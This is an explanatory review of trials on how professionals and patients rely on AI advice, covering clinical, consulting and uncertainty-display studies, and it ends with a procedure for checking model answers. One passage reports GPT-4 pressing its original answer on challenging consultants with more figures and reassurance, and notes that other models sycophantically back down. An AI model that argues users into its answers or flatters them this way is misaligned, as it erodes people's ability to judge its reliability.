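Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a trial during real consultations in Kenya. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers complete a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. The assistant read the officers' notes as they typed and raised alerts, which they could ignore.

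The researchers enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Patients were unevenly distributed among the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. But the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit, though with so few failures it could have missed a modest one.

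An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged about 92% of the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice unjustified 72% of the time. This is strong evidence of underreliance in practice, although a panel reading notes afterwards may not know that a patient could not afford a test or had already refused a drug.

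The panel also rated the AI group's notes better, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in treatment for high blood pressure. The assistant may have improved clinical officers' notes more than the care they gave, or the improvements in care may have been too small or too slow to show within two weeks.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a 2026 trial, looked for signs that doctors in ordinary care copied a chatbot's reports into their notes. The chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist and gave the specialist a report. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of doctors who had received a report from the notes of those who had not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the result would be the same if doctors had ignored the reports.

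### Patients who consult a chatbot themselves

Patients have less knowledge to help them judge a model's advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all of which are now old. The rest used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

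Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot did better at naming conditions and about equally well at choosing what to do.

Some of the loss occurred because users left out relevant information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and a model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

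More correct answers were lost when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than the models at picking out the right ones. Participants were imagining an illness from a written description, and real patients might explain their own symptoms better. Still, the result shows that underreliance and overreliance can occur in the same conversation, when a user drops the right suggestion and keeps a wrong one.

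### Consultants and a task designed to mislead

The best-known experiment in business took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting. About half worked on 18 tasks for developing and launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about a third higher.

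The other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that looked complete, but notes from interviews with company insiders contained details that changed the answer. The researchers had tested the task to make sure GPT-4 would struggle with it.

| | Without AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
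| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |

The graders who scored coherence did not know which brand was right. Even among consultants who had chosen the wrong brand, they gave higher marks to those with GPT-4. A manager who judged these reports by how well argued they were would therefore have favoured the groups that made more mistakes.

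The fall in accuracy shows that skilled people, working in their own field and with bonuses at stake, did not reliably notice that they had moved from a task GPT-4 did well to one it did badly. The introduction to prompting did not help. The group that received it did worst, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. As with the planted errors in the medical trial, the result is not an estimate of how often AI misleads consultants. It rests on a single question, and BCG writes that the researchers knew GPT-4 was likely to mislead anyone who relied on it completely for this problem.

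Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes an analysis of 72 BCG consultants who questioned GPT-4's advice on a brand recommendation of this kind. When challenged, GPT-4 typically defended its original answer with more figures, then with apologies and reassurance. Other researchers have found the opposite behavior, in which models sycophantically back down when users ask "Are you sure?" Neither response reveals much about whether the original answer was right. The consultants had better evidence in the spreadsheet and interview notes than they could get from more argument with GPT-4.

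GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model might well solve the brand problem. But newer models still make confident mistakes on company documents, as they did in Sánchez's test, which used invented memos and reports. No analysts reviewed the answers in that test, so it doesn't show how many of the errors a professional would have caught.

### Why average gains and particular harms coexist

Advice can change the outcome for the better only when the model is right and the person is wrong, and for the worse mainly when the reverse is true. To a close approximation:

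change in accuracy = (share of cases where only the model is right × share of those in which the person switches) − (share of cases where only the person is right × share of those in which the person switches)

In the dermatology study, CORA was right and the physician wrong in 23.2% of decisions. Physicians switched answers in 64.3% of those, which raised their accuracy by 14.9 percentage points. They also switched in 35.4% of the 6.5% of decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong, which lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Another 0.8 points were lost in six decisions where physicians abandoned a right answer that CORA agreed with. The net gain was 11.8 points.

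The same habits can lower accuracy on another task. Suppose that a professional is right 80% of the time and the model 60%, and that their errors are independent. Only the model is right in 12% of cases, and only the professional in 32%. At the switching rates from the dermatology study, the professional gains 7.7 percentage points by adopting the model's correct answers and loses 11.3 by adopting its wrong ones, a net loss of 3.6 points. To break even, the model would have to be right about 69% of the time. The BCG results fit this pattern, since the consultants did better with GPT-4 on the shoe tasks and worse on the brand problem.

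An average gain also does not show who benefits and who is harmed. With CORA's advice, 110 answers changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong. In a clinic, those answers would affect different patients, and the patients whose correct diagnoses were overturned would be worse off despite the average gain.

A tool with no proven average effect can still make a great difference to one person. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits the assistant from the Kenyan trial with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said she would otherwise have missed it. Her account does not contradict the trial's result, because a few such cases among thousands of mostly minor illnesses would barely change the average.

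### From a benchmark score to a particular task

A benchmark score is an average over the questions in the benchmark, so it applies to other work only if that work has a similar mix of questions. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of 900 routine cases and 100 unusual ones, getting 96% of the routine cases and 36% of the unusual ones right. For a specialist whose patients are half routine and half unusual, it would get 66% right. It might do even worse for a physician who consults it only when puzzled.

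Chanda and colleagues found that models' accuracy varied widely within dermatology. Without retrieval, GPT-5 answered 92.7% of their multiple-choice questions correctly, but only 77.1% of open-ended questions based on case reports published after its training. Gemma 3, a smaller model, fell from 76.9% to 37.5%. These drops may reflect the lack of answer options, possibly harder cases, and the fact that the models could not have seen the cases in training. A user's own questions may differ from a benchmark in all of these ways.

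How people ask the question also matters. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models' scores on questions from medical licensing exams were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the same models. For some scenarios, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while its users scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with simulated patients played by another model also gave scores that were too high.

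A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in use. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers collected 960 responses from OpenAI's health chatbot to 60 written cases. The chatbot recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it handled familiar ones such as strokes correctly. According to Medical Economics, OpenAI replied that people use the chatbot in conversations with follow-up questions, not for a single answer.

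*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports that reply. Five models from early 2026 chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time under exam-style instructions and 70.1% when given messages written as a patient might write them. But researchers wrote these messages and knew which symptoms to include. The British participants often did not know what to include, so real conversations could lower accuracy as well as raise it.

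Professionals can get a better estimate by testing the model on a sample of their own past cases with known outcomes, giving it only the information available at the time. Small samples leave a lot of doubt. If a clinic checks 30 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%, at the 95% confidence level. The estimate also covers only the model's answers, while the error rate that affects patients or clients depends on which answers the professional accepts.

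## Deciding how much to check, and which aids help

Whether to check a model's next answer depends on the model's error rate, how much harm a mistake would do, how likely a check is to find it and how much work the check takes. For example, a 3% chance of error is tolerable in a draft agenda but alarming in a drug dose.

### A rule for checking

Checking an answer pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that the check finds the error, L is the loss avoided by finding it, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose an answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, a check would find 90% of errors, and catching one would save $10,000. The expected saving is 0.03 × 0.9 × $10,000, or $270, so a check is worth doing if it costs less than that. If catching the error would save only $100, the limit falls to $2.70. For someone whose time costs $120 an hour, the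 first limit buys two and a quarter hours of checking and the second buys 81 seconds.

The rule resembles the threshold at which a model should answer instead of abstaining, except that the user makes the decision. Ibrahim and colleagues cite models of human reliance that use similar factors: how accurate people believe the system is, how accurate they believe they are, and what is at stake. Unlike the rule, which identifies the choice that would work out best on average, those models describe how people behave.

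L can be smaller than the full harm. For example, finding a wrong clause after both sides have signed a contract may save only part of the loss. The value of d depends on both the check and the error. In the court filings that LawDistrict sorted, about 53% of the errors were invented cases, which a search for the case name would expose. If a lawyer's errors followed the same pattern, that search would be worth up to $159 in the $10,000 example. For rereading an answer, d is near zero when the error is a plausible date or figure.

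A second check is worth doing only if it saves more than it costs by catching errors the first check missed. Suppose an output has a 3% chance of containing an error that would cost $10,000. A $10 search finds 60% of such errors, and a $150 review finds 90%, including all those the search finds. The search saves $180 on average, for a net gain of $170. Adding the review would catch another 30% of errors, which saves $90 on average but costs $150, so the user should stop after the search. If each error cost $20,000, the review would save another $180 on average and be worth doing.

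Checks can also raise false alarms. If 97% of answers are right, and a check leads the user to throw out 5% of those at a replacement cost of $200 each, false alarms add 0.97 × 0.05 × $200, or $9.70, to the average cost of the check.

The inputs are rough estimates, but the decision often doesn't depend on their exact values. For example, a five-minute check costs $10 at the same hourly rate. If an error would cost $10,000 and the check catches 90% of errors, checking saves money on average at any error rate above about 0.1%. The rule averages losses over many decisions, so it understates the case for checking when a single error could kill a patient or bankrupt a firm. A lawyer bound by a court rule to verify citations must verify them regardless of the calculation.

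### Directing checks to the doubtful answers

A confidence signal can make checking worthwhile by showing where errors are likely. Suppose a consultant has 200 answers, six of them wrong. Each error would cost $1,000, and a check costs $40 and finds 90% of errors. If the consultant can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, each check prevents $27 in losses on average, which is less than it costs.

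Suppose a signal flags 40 of the answers as doubtful. The table compares a signal that flags wrong answers more often than right ones with one that flags answers at random.

| Answers | Number | Wrong | Average saving per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a useful signal | 40 | 4 | $90 |
| Left unflagged by it | 160 | 2 | $11.25 |
| Flagged at random | 40 | 1.2 on average | $27 |

With the useful signal, the consultant should check the 40 flagged answers and leave the rest. The checks cost $1,600 and save $3,600 on average, a net gain of $2,000. Checking the randomly flagged answers would lose $520. The useful signal has an AUROC of 0.74, which is within the range researchers have found for real signals.

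A signal that gives every answer 97% confidence would be perfectly calibrated here. It would help the consultant decide whether to check everything or nothing, but not which answers to check.

Discrimination matters less as the stakes rise. If each error cost $10,000, checking an unflagged answer would save $112.50 on average, so it would pay to check all 200. The consultant could still use the signal to decide which answers to check first, in case time runs out.

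### Auditing a sample of one's own tasks

All these calculations need an error rate, and the best source is an audit of the user's own work. This means thoroughly checking a random sample of finished answers against evidence from outside the model. The sample is random because picking answers that look odd would make the error rate seem too high, and picking ones that are easy to check could make it seem too low.

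If 4 of 100 sampled answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 10%. In the $10,000 example, the most a check could be worth is therefore between $90 and $900. Anywhere in that range, a $60 check could be worth its price and a $1,000 check could not, but the sample is too small to show whether a $300 check could be. Finding 16 errors in 400 answers would narrow the interval to about 2% to 6%.

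If an audit finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of answers checked gives an approximate upper limit for the true error rate, at the 95% confidence level. That limit is 3% after 100 answers and 1% after 300. The auditor may also miss errors. If a thorough check catches 90% of them, finding four in 100 answers suggests a true rate of about 4.4%.

An overall error rate can hide large differences between types of work. If all four errors came from 25 questions about unusual cases, the error rate for those is 16%, and the other 75 answers contained none. A reader who applied the 4% average to everything would check the unusual cases too little and probably the routine ones too much.

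It also helps to record what went wrong (an invented fact, a misread question, an omission) and whether the person who used the answer noticed. A team can measure d by planting known errors in a few answers and counting how many its reviewers catch, much as the medical trials did. The reviewers should know in advance that errors may be planted, and someone has to remove them before the work goes out. The estimates are out of date once the supplier changes the model or the team starts using it for a different kind of task.

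### Hedges and highlighted doubts

Developers have tried to help users by displaying the model's uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) built on an earlier experiment with verbal hedges, in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions using any resources they liked. Most of them also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. Some of this group saw no hedges, while the rest saw hedges on half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in an impersonal form ("It's unclear, but it seems...").

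People without the AI got 74% of the questions right, and those who saw its unhedged answers got 64%. One likely reason is that 93% of the people without the AI reported searching the internet, compared with 19% of those with it. First-person hedges raised accuracy to 73%, almost the same as without the AI. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system in future.

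These hedges appeared equally often on right and wrong answers, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. They seem to have helped by making people more careful with a very unreliable AI. In the first-person group, people were right 52% of the time when a wrong answer carried a hedge and 44% of the time when it did not. When the AI was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy from 92% to 89%. On those estimates, randomly placed hedges would lower people's overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than about 74% of the time. With one that is right 95% of the time, people's accuracy on hedged answers would fall by about 2.4 percentage points.

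Villavicencio and colleagues tested more detailed displays of uncertainty, using similar medical questions and an AI that was again right half the time. The 192 participants had at least a bachelor's degree and did not have medical jobs. They could open links in the answer or use a search panel. One group saw no measure of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, or words shaded red according to their token probabilities. All the scores came from the model itself.

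| Display | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

Shading the words made people agree with the AI more, both when it was right (89% with shading, 83% without) and when it was wrong (57% against 52%). Readers may have assumed the unshaded words were safe to trust, but errors can also have high token probabilities.

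The scores for reasoning steps didn't change agreement, but they reduced outside checking. With the display, people opened a link for 32% of questions rather than 56%, and searched the web for 25% rather than 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so they were a poor substitute for independent evidence.

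None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. With only 48 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. The displays also relied on current methods, which tend to overstate confidence, so a more accurate signal might have done better.

An earlier experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), got a different result from highlighting. It used logic and estimation problems to compare highlighted words, a disclaimer, and answers that left out the final result so that users had to work it out from the steps. According to Martin-Boyle and colleagues, highlighting and withholding the result both reduced overreliance, but they often took extra time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. The disclaimer could also help, though *To Rely or Not to Rely?* includes the caveat that people may stop noticing a warning that never changes.

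### Explanations, sources and contradictions

An interface can also give people material for judging the answer themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and links with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with help from Theta, a fictional model that got half of them right. Theta gave its answer alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both. Participants could open the links but were asked not to do their own searches.

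| What Theta provided | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, which probably explains why people without other help followed wrong answers more often than right ones. Explanations made people follow Theta more, whether its answers were right or wrong. Links were more useful because they made people follow right answers more and wrong answers less.

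Whether to add an explanation to the links depends on how accurate the model is. When Theta was right half the time, people given only links got about 53% of the questions right, and people given both got about 52%. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time, the figures would be 69% and 74%. The explanation makes people reject fewer right answers, and with a more accurate model this outweighs the extra wrong answers they accept.

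Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link and 45 opened at least one every time they had the chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) suggests that the benefit of links may have come more from the credibility of the sources than from their content. But credibility alone should also make people more willing to accept wrong answers, and links made them less willing.

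The published figures suggest that reading the sources accounts for a little over half of the benefit of links. When Theta was wrong, people got 19.5% of the questions right without links. With links, they got 24.2% right if they opened none and 37.0% if they opened at least one. They opened at least one in a quarter of cases. People chose whether to click, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They still accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real and mostly accurate. When people opened a source, they also spent about twice as long on the question (2.1 minutes against 1.1).

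Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but also gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. People followed wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83% of the time when it did not. Only three explanations contained contradictions, so differences between the questions could explain part of this gap. Still, checking an explanation for contradictions takes little effort and requires no other source.

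More detailed evidence can change how much people trust a model without changing what they do. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had 26 researchers edit text written by a model, once with ordinary citations and once with PaperTrail, their claim-matching software. The researchers trusted the model less when they used PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text and reported similar confidence in the result. They had limited time to act on their doubts, and some found the display cluttered.

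### A traffic light for physicians

The second trial by Qazi's team, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, produced a clearer benefit. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on medical benchmarks and, for each case, a confidence rating with a red, orange or green light.

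According to the trial's registered design, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated the recommendation, and their average rating set the colour of the light. GPT-5.1 belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the recommendations, so the panel was not fully independent. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between.

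Physicians with the reminder and the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval, 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole effect came from the three flawed recommendations, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. The trial tested the two measures together, so it can't show whether the reminder, the light or the combination made the difference.

The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice. The researchers inserted the errors, so the rating models may have detected them more easily than errors that models make themselves. A mistake that the rating models share could also get a green light. Errors would be rarer than one in two, leaving fewer chances for a warning to help and more for a false alarm. Even so, this is the best evidence here that a warning about particular cases can improve professional judgment.

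### Answering before seeing the model's answer

A "cognitive forcing function" is a measure that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" this way. The usual version for AI makes users commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Another makes them consider why the AI's suggestion might be wrong.

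*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that such measures reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least in one-off decisions. They are less well tested in long conversations. The measures that most reduced overreliance also tended to be frustrating or cumbersome for users.

Users who answer a question themselves before reading the model's answer have to do at least part of the work the model was meant to save. Suppose this takes ten minutes, or $20 at $120 an hour, and helps the user catch an extra 30% of the model's errors. If the model is wrong 3% of the time, answering first pays only if each error would cost more than about $2,200. When less is at stake, the user could instead write down a rough estimate or the requirements a good answer must meet.

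An unaided answer can also be worse than the model's. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who answered first did no better than those who saw the model's analysis first. Answering first is most useful when the person knows enough for a disagreement with the model to be informative. It is also safer not to show the model that first answer, because the model may copy it.

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded 77 people using a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's replies. People who let fewer errors into their work tended to read the task carefully at the start and edit the text they pasted. Those who let in more tended to skip the initial reading and copy whole sections. Some of them hesitated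 and asked the chatbot a follow-up question, but accepted the error anyway. The study links these habits to overreliance but doesn't test whether changing them would reduce it.

### Why the aids gave different results

Part of the explanation is how informative each signal was about the answer. Links led to mostly accurate pages, and the traffic light used ratings from several models, which probably caught some of the planted errors. Shaded words reflected only one model's token probabilities. The randomly placed hedges carried no information about individual answers, but they still raised accuracy because the AI was wrong half the time, so any increase in caution helped. The AI was also wrong half the time in the experiments on links, shaded words and traffic lights, so none of them shows how well an aid works when errors are rare.

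People also responded more to a doubt stated in the first person than to the same doubt stated impersonally. The diagram of reasoning steps gave people more detail about the model's uncertainty but led them to consult fewer outside sources. A display can discourage people from checking an answer if it looks as though the checking has already been done.

A warning also helps little if people can't act on it. In the experiment on hedges, people could search the web, and their accuracy improved. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had only their own knowledge, and accurate hedges did not help them. The researchers who used PaperTrail had the evidence in front of them but little time to use it.

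The effort of checking may also explain why explanations often fail to reduce overreliance. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The checking rule predicts this, since people have less reason to check when c is high. They also have less reason when L is low, as it was for participants who lost little by being wrong. In the puzzle experiments, payment with feedback made people more selective.

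### A procedure for professional work

Each step below has a label showing what supports it. "Tested in trials" means researchers have tried the measure on people in controlled experiments, "inferred from evidence" means it follows from related findings, and "common sense" means it rests on ordinary reasoning or arithmetic. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. Estimate what an error would cost and how much checking that justifies. If the limit is lower than the cost of any useful check, and no rule requires one, use the answer and stop. (Common sense)
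2. State the scope and the exact terms in the request, and ask what facts would change the answer. (Inferred from evidence)
3. If the stakes justify the time, write down an answer before reading the model's. Otherwise, list the requirements that the answer must meet. (Tested in trials for answering first; common sense for the list)
4. Ask for sources along with the answer. (Tested in trials, with sources that were real and mostly accurate)
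5. Read the answer for contradictions and mark the claims on which the decision depends. (Inferred from evidence)
6. Put those claims to a model from another company, without showing it the first answer, and treat disagreement as a reason to check. Agreement does not replace the next step. (Inferred from evidence)
7. Check the marked claims against outside evidence, starting with those that combine the most doubt with the largest loss. Open each source and read the passage that should support the claim. (Inferred from evidence)
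8. Stop when the next check would cost more than it is likely to save. (Common sense)
9. Audit a random sample of finished answers, including some that nobody doubted, and repeat the audit when the model or the type of work changes. Use the results to update the estimates in step 1. (Common sense)
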